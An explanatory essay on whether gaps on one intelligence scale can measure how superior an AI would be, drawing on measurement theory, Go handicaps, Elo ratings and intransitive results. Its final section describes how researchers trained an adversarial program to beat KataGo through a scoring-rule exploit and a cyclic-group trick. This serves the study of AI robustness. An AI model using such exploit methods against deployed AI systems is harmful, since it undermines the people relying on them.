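# Does a gap on a single intelligence scale measure how superior an AI would be?

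## The question and the kinds of scale

Writers on artificial intelligence often arrange minds along a single line, with rats or mice near the bottom, chimpanzees higher, people above them, and future AI systems beyond the cleverest person who ever lived. Some describe how superior a future AI would be by comparing gaps on this line. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, describes future machines "as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) examines the idea that intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones. He counts a machine as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

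Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field that matters. People care about the gap between humans and such a machine because of what they infer from it. Humans keep lions in zoos and hunt them for sport, though lions are bigger, stronger and faster, and Alexander attributes this to intelligence alone. He reasons that a machine as far above Einstein as humans are above lions might have a similar advantage over people.

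The inference needs three assumptions:

1. There is one scale of intelligence, and rats, people and machines all have a place on it.
2. Distances on that scale are comparable, so that the gap from Einstein up to the machine can equal the gap from Einstein down to somebody else.
3. Distance amounts to advantage, so that a gap of a given size brings a corresponding superiority in a contest or a task.

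Chalmers acknowledges that he needs the first kind of scale. He writes that his argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence and on its being comparable between systems, and he grants that somebody might deny both. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single ranking, which they call the "linear model". They hold that any one number for general intelligence would be an arbitrary composite of many different abilities.

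But a person can accept the ranking and still doubt the distances, or accept the distances and doubt that they measure advantage. Temperature illustrates the second doubt, because equal gaps can have different consequences. Warming a frozen pond from −5 to 5 degrees Celsius melts the ice, but warming it another ten degrees does nothing further to the ice, which has already melted. Chalmers raises a related worry about minds. He argues that even given a measure of intelligence, it is a separate and difficult question which capacities rise with it, and that a link that holds among humans may not hold in artificial systems.

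### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The vocabulary for talking about distances on a scale comes largely from psychology. In the 1930s, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed to call any assignment of numerals to things by a rule a measurement, and to classify measurements by how much the numbers can change while the scale still serves its purpose.

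An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't show how far apart they are. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals; a more familiar one is finishing order in a race.

Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol run two 10,000-metre races on a track. In the first, Ann beats Beth by two hundredths of a second, and Carol finishes a full lap behind. In the second, Ann wins by a lap, and Beth barely beats Carol. Both results sheets list Ann first, Beth second and Carol third. Someone who has only the sheets can tell that Ann beat Beth, but not by how much. Subtracting one place from the next doesn't help, because the difference is always one.

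Order alone determines which of two gaps is larger only when one gap contains the other. Ann's lead over Carol was larger than her lead over Beth in both races because it included her lead over Beth. For the same reason, Chalmers's bar for superintelligence is higher than Alexander's on any scale that puts mice below people. The Einstein claim compares the gap below Einstein with the gap above him. Neither contains the other, so the order alone doesn't determine which is larger.

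On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is the standard example. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. But it would be wrong to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as warm" as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Replacing every number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, can change the unit and the zero point but preserves the meaning of an interval scale.

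A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, even when both are measured in feet or inches, because the only change allowed is multiplying every value by a positive constant. Stevens pointed out that time can be measured on both kinds of scale. Dates form an interval scale, so the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000, but durations form a ratio scale, so a four-year war lasts twice as long as a two-year war.

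The Einstein claim is that two gaps are equal, so it needs at least an interval scale. A claim that a machine will be a hundred times as intelligent as a human needs a ratio scale, and therefore an account of what zero intelligence would be. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, but added that they are meant to approximate interval scales and that psychologists had no need to define a zero.

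He accepted that psychologists took averages of ordinal scores all the time. This was strictly improper, but he thought it often led to fruitful results, and that the averages would be wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. Many statisticians have thought even this position too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that users of the classification have never dealt with the early criticisms of it, and that it ignores decades of later work in data analysis. Much of that dispute concerns which calculations an analyst may run on a set of data, but no calculation can recover the winning margin from the runners' results sheet.

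There were margins between the finishers on both days, and a stopwatch would have measured them, but the record left them out. Similarly, there may be distances between minds even if a scale of intelligence is ordinal. Calling the scale ordinal means only that nobody has produced a way to measure those distances, or at least one that works for rats, physicists and computers alike. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* makes the same point about animals and people, saying that there are many dimensions of cognitive ability and no good overall metric for comparing different organisms.

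### Changing the numbers and keeping the order

An order-preserving relabelling replaces the numbers on a scale with others in the same order, but it may stretch or shrink the gaps between them. It replaces each *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* can be any function that always rises as *x* rises. Examples include taking logarithms of positive numbers and replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 50.

One way to test a claim about a gap is to relabel the scale and see whether the claim is still true. The statistician David Hand describes the principle behind this test in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Stevens argued that because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record a length, people should use only statistics that do not depend on which unit they picked. On an ordinal scale, every relabelling that keeps the order is equally legitimate. If the order is all that anybody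 knows, a claim that is true under one set of numbers and false under another gives no information about the quantity itself.

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander explains how AI progress might go by assigning made-up numbers to various minds, warning in capitals that real IQ does not work this way. In his example, computers start level with rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. He then gives the minds a second set of numbers that keeps them in the same order, and repeats the calculation.

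| | First numbering | Year AI gets there | Second numbering | Year AI gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far again beyond Einstein | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

(The first set of dates contains a slip. At two points a year, AI would reach the chimpanzee in 2030, and every later date would also fall five years earlier. The comparison hardly changes.)

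Both numberings rank everyone in the same order, but the machine that is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot arrives in 2190 on the first and in 2060 on the second. The gap from village idiot to Einstein is nearly three times as large as the gap from rat to village idiot on the first numbering, and a sixth as large on the second.

The second numbering in this table changes the forecast as well as the labels, because Alexander keeps the pace at two points a year under both. Relabelling alone would leave the dates unchanged. If a computer draws level with Einstein in 2120, it does so whatever numbers the two are given. "Two points a year" has no content until someone fixes the spacing of the scale, and that spacing determines most of the forecast, even though the phrase sounds like a modest assumption of steady progress.

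The last row has a different problem, even if the first forecast's dates are right. Suppose AI passes Einstein in 2120 and keeps improving. On the second numbering, the machine "as far again" beyond him is whichever one is labeled 110. That could be the machine of 2121 or the machine of 2190, since either choice keeps every mind in order, so the order doesn't determine which machine the phrase refers to.

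Alexander's second numbering uses evolutionary time as its unit. He argues that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and no further time to produce an Einstein, who came out of ordinary variation between people. The result is the same crowding at the top as in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's diagram, which runs from a mouse to Einstein. Whether evolutionary time is a good unit is a question about evidence, but the claim about Einstein requires an argument of this kind because the ranking alone cannot support it.

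The same test applies to talk of an "intelligence explosion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence makes sense only if intelligences have a linear order, since otherwise there is nothing to put on the vertical axis. Exponential growth requires more than an order, because it means multiplication by the same factor in every equal period, and relabelling that preserves the order can change those factors. Suppose one machine is built each year, and the machines are labelled 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Replacing each label with its base-10 logarithm gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the same machines now show steady growth instead of exponential growth.

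Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on some measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This is a reasonable way to keep the argument going, but it relies heavily on intuition, which is presumably also where the picture of intelligence as a line came from.

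Chalmers's term AI+, which covers any system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, passes the test because it only requires ranking systems by intelligence. "Superintelligence" does not pass, because its definitions use phrases like "greatly exceeds" or "as far beyond", which also require measuring how far apart two systems are.

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, depends only partly on a scale. Alexander calls a takeoff slow if it is very gradual (in his example, AI takes fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein) and fast if it takes days or weeks. Measuring the time between matching an average adult and matching the best human requires only a ranking and a calendar, so relabelling the scale doesn't change the result. Deciding when AI is "far beyond" human level still requires a scale.

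### The rules of Go

In board games, unlike on the line from rat to Einstein, we can check a gap in skill by having the players compete. Go and chess have the best understood scales of skill, and only Go's needs explaining.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 lines by 19. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Each player tries to enclose territory, which earns points. The player with more points at the end wins, and it makes no difference whether the margin is half a point or fifty.

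In Go, Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. In a 2026 interview with the blogger Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse recalled that komi began at something like 3.5 points and rose gradually as players refined their estimates. They now consider about 7.5 points fair on a full-sized board, with the half point ruling out draws.

When one player is clearly stronger, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. In a two-stone game, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White's komi usually shrinks to half a point. Morse values that head start at about 18 points and one full stone at about 14. These are a practitioner's round figures, and they are slightly inconsistent. Black gets one extra move, and the missing komi is worth roughly another half a stone, so at 14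 points a stone, the head start would be worth about 21.

Players also hold ranks. The learners' grades, called kyu, count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks rise to around 7. Professionals have a separate series, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Between amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 5 kyu player gives an 8 kyu player three stones to give each a roughly equal chance of winning.

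Without the handicap stones, these grades would be an ordinal scale, like the places in a race. Stevens required an interval scale to have a practical operation for testing whether two gaps are equal, and the handicap provides one. If three stones make an even game both between 8 kyu and 5 kyu and between 1 dan and 4 dan, the two gaps are equal, measured in stones. Modern chess uses Elo ratings instead of handicaps. Each player's rating is a number calculated entirely from the results of games.

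## How game results become a rating

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess player, designed the rating system named after him to estimate a player's current strength as closely as possible from results against other players (quoted in Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023, *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*). Only the result counts, so a brilliant win earns no more points than a win due to an opponent's blunder.

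### From a rating gap to an expected score

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that he should get against a particular opponent. If his rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the usual formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In terms of odds, the formula means that in a game without draws, a player who leads by *D* points should win 10^(*D*/400) games for every game he loses.

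| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

At a gap of 400, the odds are exactly 10 to 1, so the stronger player should win ten of every eleven games, an expected score of 0.91. When draws are possible, different results can produce the same score. A score of 0.76 over 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

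Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds of winning. Mathematician François Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) gives an example in which player A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. Each of the two gaps is about 241 rating points, which puts A about 482 points above C.

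This multiplication is an assumption about how games work, and others are reasonable too. Elo apparently first suggested a curve based on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which gives A a 95.4% chance against C. The choice of curve hardly matters for gaps of this size. Labelle gives a mathematical justification for each curve and writes that he doesn't know which to prefer.

### What happens after a game

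After a game, the system compares the result with the expected score and moves both ratings. Orr (2012), in *Basic Rating Formulae*, gives the rule that the Irish Chess Union uses:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* is the most points a rating can change by in one game. Suppose *K* is 20, and Dana, rated 1600, plays Erik, rated 1800. Dana's expected score is 0.24. If she wins, she gains 20 × 0.76, or 15.2 points. If she draws, she gains 5.2, and if she loses, she drops 4.8. When both players have the same *K*, Erik's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

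The rule gradually corrects inaccurate ratings. If the 200-point gap is accurate and there are no draws, Dana wins about 24 games in 100. Her wins add about 365 points to her rating and her losses subtract about 365, so on average her rating stays the same. If she is only 100 points weaker than Erik, she wins about 36 games in 100. She then gains more points than she loses, and the two ratings move towards each other until the gap is about 100. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) shows that even then the ratings don't settle on exact values, but keep moving up and down around the values at which the predictions match the results.

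### Players who never meet

A large chess federation has far more pairs of players than games, so most pairs never play each other. The ratings still give a prediction for every pair. If Erik is rated 200 points above Dana, and a third player, Fay, is rated 200 points above Erik, then Fay is 400 points above Dana. The formula predicts that Fay will win ten games for every one Dana wins, even if the two have never played.

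In such a pool, the result of one game can affect other players' ratings through shared opponents. When Erik loses to Fay, his rating falls, and Dana afterwards earns fewer points for beating him. Hamilton and colleagues work out the simplest case, a pool in which only one chain of opponents connects any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along the chain connecting them. In a real pool, many chains connect the same two players, and the ratings are a compromise between the gaps those chains imply.

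Newcomers make the calculation circular, because one newcomer's rating may depend on another's. To handle this, US Chess (2025) calculates a first set of ratings for everyone in an event, then repeats the calculation using those as the opponents' ratings.

Ratings can be compared only between players who are connected by games, either directly or through a chain of opponents. Two chess clubs that start all their members at 1500 and never play outsiders will both average 1500 forever, even if every member of one could beat every member of the other. The ratings may be excellent within each club, but they can't be compared between clubs until somebody from one plays somebody from the other.

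### What the number leaves out

The zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. A player rated 2000 is therefore not twice as good as a player rated 1000.

Organisers sometimes change ratings even though players' skill hasn't changed. In March 2024, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) gave up to 400 extra points to about 350,000 players rated below 2000, according to the news report *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. FIDE wanted to correct deflation, a gradual fall in ratings that doesn't reflect any fall in skill. Stronger players received nothing, so the gaps between them and weaker players narrowed. A gap from before the change therefore doesn't represent the same difference in skill as a gap of the same size after it.

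Deflation happens in Go too. New players tend to start with low ratings, and as they improve they take points from established players whose skill hasn't changed. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) found some evidence that a player rated 2 dan in 2000 would have dropped to 1 dan by 2020 without getting any worse. The federation changed its formula in April 2021 and recalculated everyone's rating. *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, an online discussion of the change by the Go players jlt and gennan, includes the official announcement, which gives the example of a 1 kyu player whose rating rose from 1992 to 2068, allowing the player to enter tournaments as a 1 dan.

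Pools also differ from one another at any given time. The Online Go Server (OGS) announcement *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (January 2021) projected that an OGS 1 dan would be about 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one. On those figures, a European 1 dan would be about one and a half stones stronger than an American 1 dan.

### Very large gaps

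Games between badly mismatched players give almost no information about how far apart they are. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker player should win one game in 101, and at 1,000 points, one in about 317. The stronger player therefore has a 37% chance of winning all of a hundred games if the gap is 800 points and a 73% chance if it is 1,000, so a hundred straight wins do little to show which gap is correct.

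ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays someone rated 1900. FIDE's tables round the grandmaster's expected score to 100%, so winning leaves his rating unchanged. He loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a defeat. FIDE used to treat any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so he would have gained at least 0.8 points for the win. FIDE ended that rule for players rated 2650 or higher in October 2025. In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) doesn't rate a game if the gap is 600 points or more and one player is rated above 2600.

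At a gap of 750 points, the formula given above predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 76 games. The normal curve, which Labelle identifies as FIDE's, predicts about one point in 230. The two curves gave nearly the same result for A and C, but here they differ by a factor of three, and it would take hundreds of games between the same two people to find out which is more accurate.

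A very large gap is therefore estimated mostly through chains of intermediate players, and small errors in a chain can add up. Suppose eight steps of 100 points separate a beginner from a master, and the stronger player is expected to win 64% of games at each step. If the true figure is 62% at every step, each gap is 85 points. The total gap is then 680 points instead of 800, and the master's odds of beating the beginner are 50 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. These errors add up because every step is off in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

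### Counting stones

Go players can measure a gap in skill by the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs to make the game fair. This works well when games without a handicap are uninformative. A 10 kyu player would lose nearly every such game against a 4 dan, and the results would show only that the gap is large. With the right handicap, either player might win, so each result helps show whether the handicap was too big or too small. According to Labelle, chess players in the mid-nineteenth century similarly described someone's strength by the pieces a master would have to give up to make the game fair.

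The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* combines the two methods. Each amateur rank spans 100 points, so 1 kyu is 2000, 1 dan is 2100 and 6 dan is 2600. A handicap of *H* stones reduces the rating gap by 100 × (*H* − 0.5) points. The first stone counts as half because it only removes the komi that Black would otherwise give White.

In the federation's example, a player rated 1850 receives a five-stone handicap against a player rated 2400. The handicap makes up 450 points of the 550-point gap, leaving the weaker player with a 100-point disadvantage that a sixth stone would remove.

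This method also has limits. The Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview* treats a handicap stone as 100 rating points but excludes games with more than six stones.

### Why stones and odds don't convert at a fixed rate

The number of Elo points that one stone is worth varies. The software library skillratings contains the formula that the European federation has used since 2021. In an even game between players rated *r* and *s*, where *s* is higher, the stronger player's odds of winning are ((3300 − *r*) / (3300 − *s*))^7 to 1. The table gives the results for neighbouring ranks in chess-style Elo points, using the federation's point values for professionals.

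| Players | Gap in European Go points | Stronger player wins | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu and 19 kyu | 100 | 56% | 39 |
| 1 dan and 2 dan | 100 | 65% | 106 |
| 6 dan and 7 dan | 100 | 75% | 187 |
| Professional 1 dan and 2 dan | 30 | 59% | 62 |
| Professional 8 dan and 9 dan | 30 | 64% | 97 |

Each of the first three gaps is worth one handicap stone, but the gap between 6 dan and 7 dan is nearly five times as large in Elo points as the gap between 20 kyu and 19 kyu.

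The federation's explanation is that stronger players are more consistent. Beginners can lose far more than a stone's worth of points in a single mistake, and may do so several times a game, so a small difference in skill often doesn't decide who wins. Strong amateurs make fewer mistakes of that size, so an early lead is much more likely to last.

Professional ranks were never meant to be a stone apart. For most of the twentieth century, Japanese professionals earned promotion in a tournament called the Oteai, whose rules CWI's *Oteai* describes. A player two ranks below his opponent took Black without komi in every game, an advantage of about half a stone. Under the earlier rules, a player three ranks below received two stones in one game out of three and took Black in the others. The European federation provisionally sets each professional rank at 30 points, so a professional 9 dan is only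 240 points, or 2.4 stones, above a professional 1 dan. The formula still puts the 9 dan's odds of beating the 1 dan at about 36 to 1, compared with only 1.7 to 1 for a 240-point gap that starts at 20 kyu.

Estimates of how many Elo points a stone is worth at each level vary. Labelle collected figures ranging from about 50 Elo points per stone on one Go server to about 300 for professionals, though he called the professional figure a "bold extrapolation". The American Go Association used about 270 at every level, which he thought was clearly too high for weak players. The European federation's old formula gave a 1 dan a 27% chance of beating a 2 dan, and its current one gives 35%.

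Someone who worked on the revision said in the online discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the original curve was more or less a guess, because there was little data in 1996. The new curve is fitted to twenty years of tournament results.

Another participant objected that wrong ratings would distort the fit. Suppose weaker players win 20% of games at a recorded gap of 200 points, but the players are really equal in a fifth of all games at that gap. The weaker player then wins only 12.5% of the accurately rated games, so the data understates the advantage of a true 200-point gap. The objector later simulated the ordinary random movement of ratings and found its effect negligible. Systematic errors could still matter, for example if a whole region's players are underrated.

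In chess, too, the same material advantage is worth more Elo points between stronger players. Labelle fitted a rough curve to games in which one side started without some of its pieces. On his curve, an extra pawn is worth about 70 Elo points between players rated 1000 and about 340 between players rated 2600.

In the European Go rating formula, the odds of winning grow without limit as a player's rating approaches 3300, which corresponds to 13 dan. gennan (2020), in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, takes this to be roughly the level of perfect play and estimates that a perfect player could give a world champion three or four stones. Nobody has measured this, and the formula wasn't designed to find a limit. If the estimate is right, the gap between the best human and perfect play is only a few handicap stones, even though it is infinite when measured in odds.

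### What kind of scale this is

If the Elo model's assumptions hold, which they often don't in real games, ratings form an interval scale. Equal differences mean equal odds, so a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76 whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Game results can then be used to check the spacing between ratings, whereas a ranking gives only the order of the players. Stretching the top half of the scale would preserve that order, but the formula would then predict the wrong results, and anyone could detect the error by counting wins.

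Someone who stretches the rating numbers could rewrite the formula to fit them. The European Go Federation does more or less this. Its points are evenly spaced in handicap stones, and its formula converts them back to the odds of winning. Go players therefore have two scales for the same skill, and both put players in the same order. The step from 20 kyu to 19 kyu is equal to the step from 1 dan to 2 dan in stones, but only about a third as large in Elo points, which are based on odds. Whether two gaps are equal therefore depends on whether they are measured in stones or in odds.

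Ratios of gaps also have a meaning, although ratios of ratings don't. A gap of 400 points is twice a gap of 200. But doubling the gap squares the odds, from 3.2 to 1 at 200 points to 10 to 1 at 400, so twice the gap doesn't mean winning twice as often or having twice the skill.

The odds are also specific to one game and the conditions under which it is played. The European federation leaves out games with less than thirty minutes of thinking time because their results are less consistent, and FIDE keeps separate rules for rapid and blitz ratings.

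Labelle shows that even the way organisers count results can change a rating gap. When two players are 100 points apart, the stronger wins 64% of single games but about 70% of best-of-three matches. A system that rated matches instead of games would therefore put the same players about 150 points apart, though neither player's skill had changed.

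## When one number cannot predict who wins

If three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. When every pair plays equally often, each player wins half their games, so all three end up with the same Elo rating. The Elo formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every pairing, even though the same player wins that pairing every time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that Elo ratings can have no predictive power.

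Results are transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive. The Elo formula has a stricter requirement, that results be additive, meaning the A-to-B gap plus the B-to-C gap must correctly predict how A does against C.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove exactly when ratings can reproduce a full table of win probabilities. For every three players *i*, *j* and *k*, this must hold:

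log(odds that *i* beats *j*) + log(odds that *j* beats *k*) + log(odds that *k* beats *i*) = 0

In the Elo model, the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another is proportional to the gap between their ratings. The log odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must therefore add up to zero, just as a hiker who returns to her starting point must have climbed exactly as far as she descended. If the measured log odds don't add up to zero, no set of ratings will fit them.

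Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the three odds around the loop must multiply to 1. Labelle's example, with odds of 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1, meets this condition because 4 × 4 × 1/16 is 1. If Rock, Scissors and Paper each won three games in four against the one it usually beats, the product would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, not 1.

### Giving each player more numbers

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rating players on several skills is equivalent to an ordinary Elo rating if predictions use a weighted total with the same weights in every game. For example, chess players could have separate scores for openings, tactics and endgames. Each player's weighted scores would still add up to one number, and only the difference between the two players' numbers would affect the prediction.

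Their own extension, multidimensional Elo, adds a term that depends on who is playing whom. In the simplest version, each player has a rating *r* and two more numbers, *x* and *y*:

log(odds that *i* beats *j*) = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)

Swapping the players reverses the sign of the bracket, so an advantage for one is an equal disadvantage for the other. Rock-paper-scissors can be represented by giving all three players the same rating and setting (*x*, *y*) to (3, 0) for Rock, (0, 3) for Scissors and (−3, −3) for Paper. The bracket then equals 9 when Rock plays Scissors, Scissors plays Paper or Paper plays Rock. With natural logarithms, that gives the player that should win odds of about 8,000 to 1 each time. More complicated loops need more pairs of numbers.

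Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on results from seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of these programs formed a loop. They included a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
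| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended model predicts the right one in all three, but this is weak evidence that it would predict new results, because it has up to 24 numbers to fit only 28 pairings among eight programs. The loop itself is better evidence, because nobody had designed these programs to exploit each other.

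### When the order holds but the gaps don't add

Ratings can also fail when there is no loop. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%, so the order is clearly A, B, C. In Elo points, A leads B by about 35 and B leads C by about 14. These gaps add up to 49 points, which predicts that A will beat C in 57% of games, but the actual figure of 90% corresponds to a gap of 382 points. This could happen if, say, C had never learned to meet an opening that A favours and B never plays.

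No set of Elo ratings can match all three results, so the ratings can only approximate them, and the approximation depends on who plays whom. The table shows where the ratings would settle under three schedules.

| Who plays | Gap between A and C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True results | | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| A and C never meet | 49 | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| All pairs play equally often | 221 | 67% | 64% | 78% |
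| B and C never meet | 382 | 55% | 88% | 90% |

Each player's skill is the same in every row, but the gap between A and C is nearly eight times as large in the last row as in the second. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever gaps don't add, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Playing more games doesn't help unless the schedule changes too. They also note that organisers often use ratings to pair well-matched players, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other.

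The mix of players in the pool has a similar effect. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that if the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance against C.

Sometimes Elo even ranks players in the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of cases in which one player narrowly beats everyone and another beats the weakest player by a wide margin. Suppose Gina beats both Hugo and Ivan 55% of the time, and Hugo beats Ivan 95% of the time. In a long round-robin, Hugo wins 70% of his games and Gina only 55%. Elo therefore rates Hugo about 77 points above Gina and predicts that he'll beat her 61% of the time, though he wins only 45% of their games.

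To handle such cases, Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The stronger player is the favourite, and the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies determines how likely that player is to win. Greater consistency makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents but also more likely to lose to stronger ones. Similarly, in Go, a player who is one handicap stone stronger than their opponent wins far more often among strong amateurs than among beginners.

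They tested the idea on tables of results from many games, mostly between computer programs. They hid a fifth of the results in each table, and their model predicted the hidden ones better than Elo did on average. The improvements were largest in games with many loops, such as simplified poker. They also fitted the model to 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess website Lichess. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the resulting order was fully transitive. Results from tournaments in StarCraft II, a video game of war strategy, were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

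They conclude that real games are transitive but not additive. Their method classifies a game by its largest component, so for chess the conclusion describes only the main pattern, and smaller loops could remain. Lanctot and colleagues cite Sanjaya and others, who found violations of transitivity in human chess, and Tuyls and others, who found them among Go programs. The Lichess sample also included only games between players rated at least 2400 and opponents rated at least 2200, so it doesn't cover very wide rating gaps.

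### A weak program that beats KataGo

The most extreme known loop in Go spans a far wider gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves with a neural network and a search that looks ahead. The size of the search is given in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version played like a weak professional without search and, at 512 visits, was more than 600 Elo points above the best human. To get these figures, they chained together results between several programs, which assumes that rating gaps add up.

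They then trained another program, called an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. A self-play program learns from both sides' moves, but the adversary learned only from its own. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. Because the adversary started from random play, it would have lost every game to the full program and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo without search and moved to harder ones as it began to win.

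The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. When KataGo was far ahead, it would pass, and the adversary would end the game by passing too. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, territory that still contained stray enemy stones didn't count, so KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The exploit was easy to fix. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

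They repeated the training against the corrected program, and the new adversary found a weakness in the play itself. It also beat the original KataGo, without using the passing trick:

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

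The adversary begins by placing a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until it's too late and loses the ring. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The team's Go expert thought that even somebody who had played for a few months might find the saving move.

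David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge whether a group that loops round and joins itself is safe. Such groups are rare in normal games, so KataGo would have had little practice with them. More search helps but does not solve the problem. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion search visits on five positions it had misplayed with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

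Apart from this trick, the adversary is a poor player. In a month of public play on the KGS Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. Tony Wang, a novice according to the project's page *Human games*, also beat it, by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. KataGo can beat top professionals, who could easily beat a 17 kyu player, yet it loses to the adversary. An Elo estimate based only on the 97.3% score at 4,096 visits would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo.

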